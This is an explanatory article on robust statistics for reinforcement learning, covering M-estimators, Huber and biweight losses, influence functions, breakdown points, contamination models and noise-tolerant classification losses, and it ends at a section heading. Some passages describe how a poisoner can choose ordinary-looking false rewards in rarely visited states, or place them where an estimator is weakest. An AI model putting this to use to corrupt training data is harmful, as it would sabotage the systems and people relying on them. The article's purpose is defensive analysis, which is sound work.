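# Robust statistics as a defence for reinforcement learning: M-estimators, influence functions and what they guarantee

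## What kind of problem is corrupted training data?

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are wrong or extreme. Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Engineers use it to train robots, recommendation systems and language models. The rewards come from sensors, customers' clicks, human raters or automatic checkers. All of these sources produce errors, and people who want to sabotage the training can tamper with some of them. Researchers have therefore applied tools from robust statistics to reinforcement learning, hoping to limit how much a small share of bad records can affect a trained agent.

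### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In a simple example, a cart carries goods through a row of three rooms, always starting in room 1. There it can turn left to a side door, where a delivery pays 7, or go right into room 2. From room 2 it can only go to room 3, and from room 3 only to the main door, where a delivery pays 10. The rooms are the states, left and right are the actions, the payments are the rewards, and each move from one state to the next is a transition. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, here 0.9, so later rewards count for less.

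The value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards when the agent follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and then follows the policy. Going right is worth 10 in room 3, 0.9 × 10 = 9 in room 2, and 8.1 in room 1. Since the side door gives a reward of only 7, the cart should go right.

An agent has to estimate these numbers from records, each holding a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Value-based methods treat this as a regression problem. For each record they compute a Bellman target, r + γV(s′), which is the reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state s′, and fit Q(s, a) to it. V(s′) is itself an estimate, usually the largest current value of Q in that state. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters θ directly, in the direction of the average of A(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s).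 Here π(a|s) is the probability of the action, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and the advantage A is how much better the action scored than a baseline. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

In online learning, the agent collects new records as its policy changes, whereas in offline learning it learns from one fixed dataset and cannot interact further with the environment.

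For language models, the action is usually a whole response to a prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker grades the model's answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores each response against the others sampled for the same prompt, using the group as the baseline.

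### How one wrong reward spreads

Suppose the cart's log holds a hundred records of moving right from each room, and in one record from room 3 a faulty sensor wrote −1,000 instead of the true reward of 10. Least-squares regression estimates the value of that move by the mean of its targets, which is now (99 × 10 − 1,000)/100 = −0.1. The records from rooms 1 and 2 are all correct, but their targets depend on this estimate. The value of going right is therefore 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09 in room 2 and 0.9 × (−0.09) = −0.081 in room 1. The side door still gives a reward of 7, so the agent turns left in room 1.

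In an ordinary regression with a separate estimate for each room, the bad record would have spoiled only the estimate for room 3. Here one wrong reward among 300 records produced 201 wrong targets. A neural network shares parameters between states, so ordinary regression with a network also spreads errors, but the Bellman target gives them a second way to spread. Discounting shrinks the error as it passes back through the rooms, from 10.1 in room 3 to about 8.2 in room 1. But with γ = 0.99, a common choice for long tasks, more than a third of the error would remain after a hundred steps.

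Policy gradient methods can avoid this chain by using the rewards of whole episodes, where an episode is one run from start to finish. The bad reward then counts towards the return of every action before it. The first move of the spoiled episode gets a return of −810 instead of the 8.1 it earned, so the gradient makes that move less likely, with a hundred times the usual weight.

Online learning can make such an error permanent. Once the cart always turns left, it never visits room 3 again unless its designers make it explore, so it never collects the correct records that would dilute the false one. An error that inflates a reward is less likely to last, because the agent returns to the place where new data can correct it.

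Reinforcement learning may also receive dirtier data than supervised learning does. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, argue that specialists collect and clean the data for supervised learning, whereas agents learn from raw feedback. They point to a chatbot that a small group of Twitter users taught to make racist remarks, and to recommendation systems that fake clicks and reviews can fool. The contrast holds for curated laboratory datasets, but much less for the web-scale data behind current models. Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024), in *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*, observe that modern datasets across machine learning are so large that curating them by hand is extremely hard. The more durable reason for concern is that errors spread through targets and through the agent's own behaviour.

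### What robust statistics promises

If the learner in the example had taken the median of the hundred rewards from room 3, its estimate would have stayed at 10. Statisticians knew of methods like this long before they had a theory of them. Trimmed means, which drop the extreme values before averaging, go back at least to 1821. For most of the time before the theory, statisticians regarded the mean as the proper choice and outliers as a nuisance to remove by hand.

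Around 1960, John Tukey, a statistician at Princeton, recognised how badly some standard methods react to seemingly minor departures from their assumptions. He was apparently the first to do so, according to Huber (2002) in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*. Tukey's example mixed a standard normal distribution with a small fraction of draws from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation. Nobody would notice such a mixture by looking at a plot. But Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reports that when 10% of the draws come from the wider distribution, the efficiency of the mean falls to about 70%. This means the best estimator is about as precise with 70 observations as the mean is with 100.

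Measures of spread are more sensitive to contamination. When the data are exactly normal, the average absolute distance from the centre is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation, which squares each distance. According to Hampel, contaminating a fraction 0.0018 of the data, fewer than two observations in a thousand, is enough to make the average absolute distance the more efficient of the two.

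Peter Huber supplied a theory in 1964. His paper, *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (reprinted as Huber, 1992), treats a normal distribution with contamination and derives estimators, intermediate between the mean and the median, that are the most robust in a precise sense. These estimators are based on what is now called the Huber loss. In *A Conversation with Peter Huber* (Buja and Künsch, 2008), Huber credits Frank Anscombe with the idea behind the trade-off, which is to give up a little accuracy on clean data as insurance against disaster on bad data.

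In his 1968 thesis and a 1974 article, Frank Hampel added ways to measure how much protection a robust estimator gives. The influence function is the rate at which an estimate changes when a tiny amount of data is added at one point. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far. The lecture notes *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) compare these measures, as Huber did, to asking how a bridge responds to a slight disturbance and how large a disturbance it survives.

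Robust methods are meant to limit the damage from a small fraction of bad data, and for the simplest problem, estimating the centre of a normal distribution, that damage can be calculated. The *Short course on robust statistics* gives a formula for the median's largest possible error in a very large sample. If 10% of the data come from an arbitrary distribution and the rest from the normal one, the median is at most 0.14 standard deviations from the true centre, while the mean can be any distance away. No estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data can guarantee a smaller error. Collecting more data does not help, because the fraction of bad data stays the same.

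### Two models of contamination

Any such guarantee depends on what the source of the bad data can do. The contamination fraction, ε, is the share of the training data that is wrong. Under Huber contamination, each data point is drawn with probability ε from an arbitrary distribution Q and otherwise from the true distribution P, so the whole sample comes from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. An adversary may choose Q, but which points are replaced, and how many, is random. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that the model fixes only the expected number of bad points. With 100 records and ε = 0.1, the expected number is 10, but 15 would not be unusual.

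Under adaptive contamination, an adversary who sees the complete data and knows the algorithm can choose which points to replace and what to replace them with, up to a fraction ε of the total. If a log of 1,000 records has only five from room 3 and ε is 1%, the adversary may change ten records, so it can falsify all five from room 3 and five others. Under Huber contamination, the chance that all five records from room 3 are corrupted is one in ten billion.

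How much this extra power matters depends on the task. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) compare the adaptive adversary with an oblivious one, who knows the algorithm and the true distribution but must choose the corruption before the sample is drawn. Estimating the mean of a Gaussian takes about the same number of samples against either adversary. Testing whether the mean is zero, an easier task, takes more samples against the adaptive adversary for a range of small ε. Where such a gap exists, keeping the training data secret is a partial defence. However, Canonne and colleagues also give strong evidence that computationally efficient tests need the larger sample against either adversary, so the gap seems to exist only for very slow algorithms.

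Other general results point in the opposite direction. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) proves that Huber's model is equivalent to an adaptive version in which the adversary inspects the sample and adds points to it, although the equivalence requires a larger sample. In the version of the proof in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024), the learner collects more points than its algorithm needs and passes on only some of them, so the adversary cannot tune its additions to the exact set in use. An agent with a fixed dataset may not have enough points to do this. The theorem also does not cover the attack on room 3, which destroyed good records, because Huber's model does not let the adversary single those out.

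In reinforcement learning, we must also specify what counts as a data point. Zhang and colleagues count episodes. Their adversary sees the action, the reward and the next state at every step. In at most a fraction ε of all episodes, it may replace the reward and the next state with anything. They prove that for every algorithm there is a decision problem on which, with probability at least 1/4, the algorithm fails to come within ε/(2(1 − γ)) of the best policy's value, however much data it collects. The proof sets up two problems that no single policy solves well and lets the adversary make one look like the other. Average rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so values can reach 1/(1 − γ), and the unavoidable loss is ε/2 of the full range. As with the median's 0.14, the loss is not zero, but it is small when ε is small.

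### Heavy tails, random errors and poisoning

An extreme value in a log can have three quite different origins, and they call for different responses.

An extreme value in the data may be correct. Suppose the sensor in room 3 worked, and −1,000 is the real penalty for a collision that happens on one trip in a hundred. Then −0.1 is the correct value of the move, the cart should turn left, and an estimator that sets the −1,000 aside sends it towards the collisions. The problem is worse when penalties have no natural limit, because their distributions can be heavy-tailed, with extreme values common enough to make high moments, sometimes even the variance, infinite. Hampel gives the distribution of incomes as a case where robust methods do not apply if one wants the true average, and advises readers to take great care over the tails and "otherwise hope and pray".

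Robust estimators are also standard for uncorrupted heavy-tailed data, where the plain mean is unreliable. If the variance σ² is finite and we accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, the best general bound on the error of the mean of n points is σ√(1000/n). Better estimators achieve a constant times σ√(6.9/n), because their bound replaces 1000, the reciprocal of the failure chance, with its natural logarithm. Cherapanamjeri and Lee prove that any deterministic estimator that withstands adaptive contamination also succeeds on uncorrupted heavy-tailed data, with a failure probability that shrinks exponentially in n. They argue that such an estimator must be right on every dataset that can be turned into a good one by changing a limited number of points, and that nearly all random samples are that close to a good one. The converse is false, because some optimal estimators for heavy-tailed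 data fail when an adversary tampers with the sample.

This theorem does not ensure that the cart picks the right door. For a constant ε, it guarantees an error of order σ√ε, and σ is about 100 when there are collisions on one trip in a hundred. At ε = 0.01, the permitted error is therefore about 10, up to a constant. An estimator that returns 10 when the true value is −0.1 satisfies the guarantee but leads the cart to the wrong door.

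A second possibility is that the value is a random error. Small measurement noise averages out and needs no special treatment, but gross errors, such as misplaced decimal points, copying mistakes or readings from a broken sensor, do not average out. Hampel collected estimates of how common gross errors were: about 10% in engineering data, 8–12% in a spot check of medical records, 5% certain and 2% suspected in readings of seismograms, and from under 1% to 20% in industrial data. He concluded that 5–10% of wrong values were the rule. These figures come from the age of hand-copied records and are a poor guide to error rates in a modern log, but they explain why the early theory treated contamination of this size as normal. Huber's model suits errors that occur regardless of what the record contains. It is much less suited to a checker that always rejects the same kind of correct answer, because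 those errors, though unplanned, are concentrated in one kind of record and all push in the same direction.

The third origin is poisoning, in which someone chooses the false records to change what the agent learns. A poisoner has no reason to write an extreme value such as −1,000, because values that look ordinary are harder to find and a handful of them in a rarely visited state can do as much harm. Adaptive contamination is the natural model for poisoning. Robust estimation does not stop all of it.

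A broken sensor and a real collision can produce identical logs even though they call for opposite policies, so one often cannot tell them apart from the numbers alone. A robust estimator therefore always relies on an assumption from outside the data that the rare extreme records are not the ones that matter.

### Other meanings of "robust"

Distributionally robust learning guards against a change in the environment after training, by minimising the worst expected loss over all distributions near the observed one. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, call this approach pessimistic and robust statistics optimistic, because robust statistics is meant to undo damage that has already happened. Distributionally robust learning would tend to give the −1,000 more weight, while robust statistics would tend to give it less. Doubly robust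 estimation combines a model of the rewards with a model of how the logged actions were chosen. It is accurate if either model is right, but it does not protect against false records. Resistance to perturbed inputs concerns a finished system, such as a vision model that misreads a traffic sign because someone has put a sticker on it. The system's training data may have been clean.

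## How do M-estimators limit the pull of an outlier?

The mean and the median are both M-estimators, where M stands for "maximum likelihood-type". An M-estimator is the number T that minimises the total loss Σρ(xᵢ − T), where the loss function ρ assigns a penalty to each residual (the difference between a data point xᵢ and the estimate T). Squared loss gives the mean and absolute loss gives the median. Peter Huber and John Tukey designed losses that are nearly quadratic for small residuals and grow more slowly, or stop growing, for large ones.

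### Losses and score functions

The slope of the total loss is zero at the minimum, so Σψ(xᵢ − T) = 0, where ψ is the derivative of ρ and is called the score function. It measures how hard a data point with a given residual pulls on the estimate, and the estimate lies where the upward and downward pulls cancel.

The table gives the loss and score for a residual u. The formulas for Huber's loss and Tukey's biweight follow *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (Loh, 2015). The last column shows the estimates computed from the values 9, 10, 10, 11 and 1000, with δ = 1 for Huber's estimator and the usual c = 4.685 for the biweight.

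| Estimator | Loss ρ(u) | Score ψ(u) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | u²/2 | u | 208 |
| Median | ∣u∣ | −1 below zero, +1 above | 10 |
| Huber | u²/2 if ∣u∣ ≤ δ, otherwise δ∣u∣ − δ²/2 | u, clipped to the range from −δ to δ | 10.33 |
| Biweight | (c²/6)(1 − (1 − u²/c²)³) if ∣u∣ ≤ c, otherwise c²/6 | u(1 − u²/c²)² if ∣u∣ ≤ c, otherwise 0 | 10 |

At the mean of 208, the outlier pulls up with a force of 792, and the other four points together pull down with the same force. If the outlier increases from 1000 to a million, the mean moves to 200,008.

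At the Huber estimate of 10.33, the outlier's upward pull is capped at 1. The 9 pulls downwards with a force of 1, each 10 pulls downwards with 0.33, and the 11 pulls upwards with 0.67, so the sum is zero. Changing the 1000 to a million, or even to 12, would not alter this sum, because a residual of 1.67 is already past the threshold. The Huber estimate therefore reflects that one point lies above the others, but not how far above. With a very large δ it becomes the mean, and as δ shrinks towards zero it approaches the median.

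The biweight is a redescending estimator, meaning its score returns to zero for large residuals. The outlier at 1000 therefore has no pull, and the other four points give an estimate of 10.

Software often computes such estimates by reweighting. When Σψ(xᵢ − T) = 0, T is a weighted mean in which a point with residual u has weight ψ(u)/u. The algorithm starts from the median, computes the weights, takes the weighted mean, and repeats these last two steps until the estimate stops changing. In the Huber case, the 9 ends up with a weight of 0.75, the 10s and the 11 with 1, and the 1000 with about 0.001.

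All four methods estimate the same number when the good data are symmetric around a centre. If the good data are skewed, they estimate different numbers and only the mean estimates the expected value, so the others give a biased estimate of it even if every record is correct.

### The influence of a single point

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats the influence function as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. For an M-estimator the derivation takes a few lines. Let F be the distribution of the good data, and let T be the value that the estimate approaches in large samples, so that E[ψ(X − T)] = 0 when X comes from F. Now replace a fraction ε of F by a single point x. The new estimate, T(ε), satisfies

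(1 − ε) E[ψ(X − T(ε))] + ε ψ(x − T(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate this with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The factor (1 − ε) contributes −E[ψ(X − T)], which is zero, and the other terms leave

ψ(x − T) − E[ψ′(X − T)] · IF(x) = 0,

where IF(x) is the derivative of T(ε) at ε = 0, which is the influence function. Therefore

IF(x) = ψ(x − T) / E[ψ′(X − T)].

The numerator is the pull of the added point, and the denominator measures how strongly the rest of the data resist a shift in the estimate. For Huber's estimator, ψ′ is 1 inside the threshold δ and 0 outside it, so the denominator is the share of the data within δ of the estimate.

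Tukey's sensitivity curve applies the same idea to an actual sample. Huber describes it as adding a point to the data and multiplying the resulting change in the estimate by the new sample size. Adding 1000 to the four values 9, 10, 10 and 11 moves the Huber estimate from 10 to about 10.33, so the curve's value is 5 × 1/3, or about 1.67. The formula gives the same value when the outlier's pull of 1 is divided by 3/5, the fraction of residuals inside the threshold. For the mean, the curve's value is 990.

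The influence function is a multiple of the score ψ, so the shape of ψ determines how an estimator treats outliers. For the mean, both the score and the influence grow without limit. For the median and Huber's estimator, they level off. The biweight's influence rises, then falls, and is zero for points beyond c. On standard normal data, the largest influence of a point is 1.25 for the median and 1.64 for Huber's estimator with a threshold of 1.345. If 1% of the data are wrong, they can shift these estimates by about 0.013 and 0.016 standard deviations, respectively.

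The *Short course on robust statistics* proves that Huber's estimator, which uses the clipped score, is also optimal by a criterion of Hampel's. It has the smallest variance on clean normal data among estimators whose influence stays below a chosen bound. A tighter bound requires a smaller δ, which increases the variance.

### Why influence is not enough

The influence function is a derivative at ε = 0, so its predictions are reliable only when ε, the fraction of bad data, is small. For the median of normal data, it predicts a largest shift of 1.25ε standard deviations. At ε = 10% this gives 0.125, close to the true worst case of 0.14. At 40% the prediction is 0.50, but the true worst case is 0.97. At 50% the prediction is 0.63, but bad data can move the median any distance. According to a rule of thumb reproduced in the *Short course on robust statistics*, the linear prediction is quite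 accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it.

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. Hampel defined it for large samples. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the version for finite samples to work by David Donoho in 1982 and by Donoho and Huber in 1983. For the mean of n points, the finite-sample breakdown point is 1/n, because a single bad point can move the mean arbitrarily far.

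Counting the pulls gives the breakdown point of Huber's estimator. Suppose the 11 in the example also becomes 1000. The two outliers pull upwards with a combined force of 2. The three good points can pull downwards with a force of up to 3, so they balance the outliers at 10.5. If one of the 10s becomes 1000 as well, the three outliers can pull with a force of up to 3 and the two remaining good points with at most 2, so the estimate jumps to 999.33. The estimate stays near the good points as long as they outnumber the bad ones. Huber (1984) proves in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that every M-estimator of location with a symmetric loss and a bounded, monotone score has a breakdown point of 1/2. The breakdown point is typically slightly lower for estimators with a bounded loss, such as the biweight.

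A high breakdown point is a weak guarantee because it rules out only unlimited errors. In his 2002 essay on Tukey, Huber wrote that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point near 50% is just as foolish as uncritically using procedures that break down below 5%.

Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, ask how many points must change to move an estimate by a given amount. For M-estimators with a convex loss, they derive an exact answer by moving m points from one end of the sample to infinity on the other side and checking whether the remaining points still keep the estimate's shift within that amount. The threshold breakdown point is the smallest m for which they cannot, divided by the sample size n.

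In the cart example, the number of false records needed to change the decision depends on how far the estimate must shift. Suppose the log holds a hundred correct rewards of 10 from room 3, and the learner uses the Huber loss with δ = 1. The cart turns left only if the estimate for room 3 falls below 8.64, a drop of 1.36, which takes 50 false records. If the side door gave a reward of 8 instead of 7, a drop of 0.12 would change the decision, which would take only 11 false records. The estimator and its breakdown point are the same in both cases. When two actions have nearly the same value, a robust estimator therefore protects the choice between them much less than its breakdown point suggests.

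### Quantile loss

The median belongs to a family of estimators in which points above and below the estimate can pull on it with different force. For a level τ between 0 and 1, the quantile loss of a residual u is τu if u is positive and (1 − τ)∣u∣ if u is negative. Points above the estimate therefore pull it up with a force of τ, and points below pull it down with a force of 1 − τ. These pulls cancel when a share τ of the data lies below the estimate, so the τ-quantile minimises the total loss, and with τ = 0.5 this is the median.

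In the example, τ = 0.7 gives an estimate of 11. The 1000 pulls upwards with 0.7, the three lower points together pull downwards with 0.9, and the 11 itself balances the remaining 0.2. With τ = 0.9, the outlier's upward pull of 0.9 exceeds the other four points' combined downward pull of 0.4, so the estimate is 1000 and would rise to a million if the outlier did.

Quantile estimates all have bounded influence when the density at the quantile is positive, but their breakdown points differ widely. In a large sample, the breakdown point of the τ-quantile is the smaller of τ and 1 − τ. On standard normal data, a point above the 0.9-quantile has an influence of 5.1 on that quantile's estimate, four times the median's, and bad data making up 10% of the sample can move the estimate arbitrarily far. *A Review of Recent Advances in High-Dimensional Quantile Regression*, by Qiu, Peng and colleagues,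 recommends quantile regression for studying the tails of a distribution, which is a different purpose from resisting outliers. The quantiles that describe the tails best are the ones that outliers move most easily.

### Choosing the Huber threshold

In 1964 Huber showed which threshold to use if a fraction ε of otherwise normal data is wrong and the contamination is symmetric. In a large sample, the variance of an M-estimate is V/n, where V = E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])². For the mean, V is the variance of the contaminated distribution, which can be as large as one likes. A bounded, monotone score puts a ceiling on V. Huber proved that the clipped score has the lowest ceiling of all, provided that δ solves

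2φ(δ)/δ − 2Φ(−δ) = ε/(1 − ε),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The proof in the *Short course on robust statistics* treats the problem as a game in which the statistician picks the score and an opponent picks the contamination. The Huber estimator's variance is largest when the distribution is normal in the middle and has exponential tails. The Huber estimator is the maximum-likelihood estimator for that distribution, so no other score gives a smaller variance there. Neither player can therefore gain by changing only their own choice.

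Solving the equation numerically gives a threshold of 1.95 standard deviations at ε = 1%, 1.40 at 5%, 1.14 at 10% and 0.86 at 20%. The loss should therefore become linear at smaller residuals when more contamination is expected.

Textbooks and software often use 1.345 instead, because it makes the Huber estimator 95% as efficient as the mean on clean normal data (Klooster and Nielsen, 2025, *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*). In Huber's equation, 1.345 corresponds to ε of about 5.8%. People confuse the two rules because one involves 5% contamination and the other a 5% loss of efficiency. For example, Uehara (2026), in *Bayesian X-Learner*, prints the equation but gives 1.345 as its solution at ε = 5%. The error makes little practical difference, because the worst-case V at 5% contamination is about 1.26 with either threshold.

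Mistakes about the units of the data are far more serious. These thresholds are multiples of the standard deviation of the good data. Suppose someone records the five values in thousands, as 0.009, 0.010, 0.010, 0.011 and 1, but leaves δ at 1. No residual reaches the threshold, so the Huber loss is quadratic throughout and the estimate is the mean, 0.208.

We therefore have to estimate the scale too, and the outlier can distort that estimate. The original five values have a standard deviation of 443, so a threshold of 1.345 standard deviations is 595, which gives a Huber estimate of 159. A common alternative to the standard deviation is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the points from their median, multiplied by 1.48 to match the standard deviation on normal data. For the five values, this scaled deviation is 1.48, which lowers the threshold to 1.99 and the estimate to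 10.5.

A more awkward limitation of Huber's theorem is that it assumes symmetric contamination, so errors on the two sides cancel on average and affect only the variance. A sensor that always fails low, or a seller who inflates reviews, produces errors in one direction, which leave a bias that does not shrink as data accumulate. In *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001) simulated normal samples in which every bad point lay 4 standard deviations from the centre, on the same side. For each sample, they computed a Huber estimate with a threshold of 1.345 and a 95% confidence interval for the true centre. With 10% contamination, the intervals contained the true centre 91% of the time in samples of 20, but only 39% of the time in samples of 200. In the larger samples, the intervals extended about 0.175 on either side of an estimate with a bias of about 0.18.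 Even with 5% contamination, the intervals from samples of 200 contained the true centre only 82% of the time.

Fraiman and colleagues computed the thresholds that give the shortest reliable intervals when the contamination may be one-sided. At ε = 5% and a confidence level of 95%, the best threshold falls from 1.16 for 20 observations to 0.55 for 500. As the sample grows, the variance shrinks but the bias remains, so the best estimator moves towards the median, which has the smallest worst-case bias. With thousands of records for the same quantity, Huber's threshold of 1.40 is too high if the errors may all point the same way.

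### What redescending losses gain and cost

The biweight avoids the bias from distant errors by giving them zero weight. Klooster and Nielsen study samples with a fixed share of outliers, all of which move further away as the sample grows. The median and the Huber estimate stay bounded, but both converge to the wrong value if the outliers lie on one side. The biweight converges to the true centre as long as the good data make up a large enough majority. For normal data with a known scale, their formula gives a limit of about 47% outliers.

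This advantage disappears when the bad points lie close to the good ones. The biweight's score is largest at a residual of c/√5, about 2.1 standard deviations, and an adversary who knows this will place the false data there. The table compares the estimators on standard normal data with a known scale. The last column gives the largest shift, in standard deviations, that 10% contamination can cause in a large sample.

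| Estimator | Efficiency on clean data | Largest influence | Breakdown point | Largest shift at ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | unlimited | 1/n | unlimited |
| Median | 64% | 1.25 | 1/2 | 0.14 |
| Huber, δ = 1.345 | 95% | 1.64 | 1/2 | 0.18 |
| Biweight, c = 4.685 | 95% | 1.77 | about 0.47 | 0.20 |

The biweight resists gross errors better than the other three estimators, but it is the least resistant of the three robust estimators to carefully placed errors. Huber also objected that its score falls too steeply on the flanks. The derivative ψ′ is negative where the score falls, so a cluster of points there reduces E[ψ′], the denominator in the formulas for influence and variance, and makes the estimate less stable.

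Redescending losses are also harder to minimise. A convex loss such as Huber's has no false minima, so any sensible algorithm reaches a best solution from any starting point. The biweight loss is not convex. In the example, its lowest point is at T = 10, but it also has a local minimum at T = 1000, where the outlier's residual is zero and the other four points are too far away to have any pull. An algorithm that starts from the mean, 208, does not move, because every point is more than 4.685 away and so has no pull.

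Loh deals with this problem in two steps, first fitting with a Huber loss and then improving that fit with a redescending loss. For regression with heavy-tailed errors and well-behaved inputs, Loh proves that if gradient descent starts within a fixed distance of the true coefficients, it stays in that region and converges quickly to a solution there.

The biweight also depends more than Huber's estimator on the estimate of scale. If the estimated scale is much too small, c becomes so small that good points no longer affect the estimate, and a tight cluster of outliers can determine it. If the scale is too large, outliers regain some of their pull. Klooster and Nielsen show that the standard robust scale estimates, including the median absolute deviation, do not converge to the right value under contamination. For example, when 10% of the data lie far out on one side, the median absolute deviation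 is about 14% too large. This error does little damage to the location estimate, but it makes the usual standard errors unreliable.

### Bad inputs and leverage

In a regression, each record has an input x as well as a response y, and an M-estimator minimises Σρ(yᵢ − bxᵢ) over the slope b. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ ψ(yᵢ − bxᵢ) xᵢ = 0.

The score limits only the first factor in each term. The second factor, the input, has no limit and multiplies the pull. Statisticians call this effect leverage.

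Suppose we fit a line through the origin to five records with inputs 1 to 5 and responses equal to the inputs, so the true slope is 1. If someone types the last response as 5000 instead of 5, least squares gives a slope of 455, while the Huber loss with δ = 1 gives 1.17. If the error is instead in the last input, so that the record has an input of 5000 and a response of 5, both methods give a slope of 0.001. At a slope of 1, the bad record would pull the slope down with a force of 1 × 5000, while the other four can pull it up with at most 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. The line has to pass almost exactly through the bad point before that point's residual is small enough for the pulls to balance.

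The influence function has the same structure. In the *Short course on robust statistics*, it is the product of an influence of the residual, which a bounded ψ limits, and an influence of position, which grows with the input. One record with an extreme enough input can move the slope to any value, so the breakdown point of Huber regression is 1/n, the same as for least squares. The breakdown point of 1/2 applies only to estimating a single centre.

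A redescending loss helps only if the algorithm starts near the right slope. At a slope of 1, the record with an input of 5000 has a residual of −4995, and the biweight gives it zero weight. But the biweight loss has another local minimum near a slope of 0.001, where a preliminary Huber fit would start the search. The two-step method therefore needs inputs without such extreme values.

One remedy is to multiply each record's pull by a weight that shrinks as the input grows, keeping the product of weight and input bounded. Another is to discard suspicious inputs before fitting. Loh, in *Robust regression revisited*, filters the inputs this way and then uses a modified Huber regression. Both remedies can make the slope estimate less precise, because extreme inputs that are correct carry the most information about the slope. If the record with the input of 5000 had a correct response of 5000,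 it would determine the slope far more precisely than the other four together, but a weight based on the input alone would still reduce its pull by the same amount.

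## Which losses tolerate wrong labels?

An M-estimator limits the damage from a bad record by giving less weight to large residuals. But much of the feedback in reinforcement learning consists of class labels, such as a rater's preference between two responses or a checker's mark of right or wrong. If an inspector records a damaged parcel as intact, the record holds an ordinary value, and the only sign of the mistake is that similar parcels are labelled damaged.

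Whether a wrong label stands out depends on what the model has learnt so far. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and training usually minimises the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the recorded label. With two classes, the model starts by giving each label a probability of about 0.5, so right and wrong labels have the same loss of about 0.69. Once the model gives the right label a probability of 99%, a wrong label has a loss of 4.6 and a right one a loss of 0.01. The wrong label is now an outlier and has a strong effect on training. A large neural network can then memorise the wrong label, which lowers its loss until it no longer stands out.

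### How labels go wrong

*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) distinguishes several kinds of label noise. Under uniform noise, every label has the same probability ε of being wrong, and all the wrong classes are equally likely. Under class-dependent noise, the probabilities depend on the true class, as when inspectors miss damage more often than they report damage that isn't there. Under input-dependent noise, they depend on the item itself, as when inspectors miss hairline cracks but always notice crushed corners.

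If inspectors miss most hairline cracks, most parcels with these cracks carry the wrong label, and no loss function can detect this from the labels alone. Uniform noise is much milder because, with k classes, the correct label remains more common than any single wrong one as long as the fraction of wrong labels, ε, is below (k − 1)/k. For example, with ten classes and 80% wrong labels, the correct label appears on 20% of the records and each wrong one on about 9%.

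### Losses that add up to a constant

Let L(i) be the loss of a prediction when the recorded label is i. Ghosh and colleagues call a loss symmetric if L(1) + … + L(k) equals the same constant C whatever the model predicts. Uniform noise keeps the true label y with probability 1 − ε and puts each other label in its place with probability ε/(k − 1). The expected loss is therefore

(1 − ε) L(y) + (ε/(k − 1)) (C − L(y)) = εC/(k − 1) + (1 − εk/(k − 1)) L(y).

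The first term on the right is the same for every model. When ε < (k − 1)/k, the factor in front of L(y) is positive, so the noisy loss ranks models in the same order as the clean loss and the same model minimises both.

Absolute error meets the condition. It adds up the distances between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the rest. The total is 2 − 2p, where p is the predicted probability of the recorded label. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the losses of all k labels sum to 2k − 2. Cross-entropy does not meet the condition. With two classes, its losses sum to 1.39 when the model gives each class a probability of 50%, and to 4.62 when it gives one class 99%, so label noise adds a penalty for confident predictions.

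Suppose a certain kind of parcel is always damaged and 20% of its labels are wrong. If the model gives "damaged" a probability of p, the expected absolute error is 0.8 × 2(1 − p) + 0.2 × 2p = 1.6 − 1.2p, which is smallest at p = 1, the correct value. The expected cross-entropy is smallest at p = 0.8, which is the wrong probability, but the model still predicts "damaged". In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) prove that, for two classes with uniform noise, all the usual losses lead to the right classification if the model can represent any function and has unlimited data. Under uniform noise, cross-entropy therefore leads to wrong classifications when the model is too simple or there is too little data.

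Ghosh and colleagues trained networks on clean labels and on labels with 60% uniform noise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the noise reduced accuracy from 99% to 59% with cross-entropy, but only from 99% to 98% with absolute error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reduced accuracy from 78% to 31% with cross-entropy and to 53% with absolute error.

The guarantee for absolute error is weaker when the noise is not uniform. For class-dependent noise, the proof requires that some model achieve zero loss on clean data and that each class keep its correct label more often than it receives any particular wrong one. If the noise rate varies between inputs, with wrong labels spread evenly, and no model can achieve zero clean loss, Ghosh and colleagues can only bound the learned model's clean loss. With ten classes and a noise rate of at most 45% on any input, that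 loss is at most twice the best possible.

### A compromise with cross-entropy

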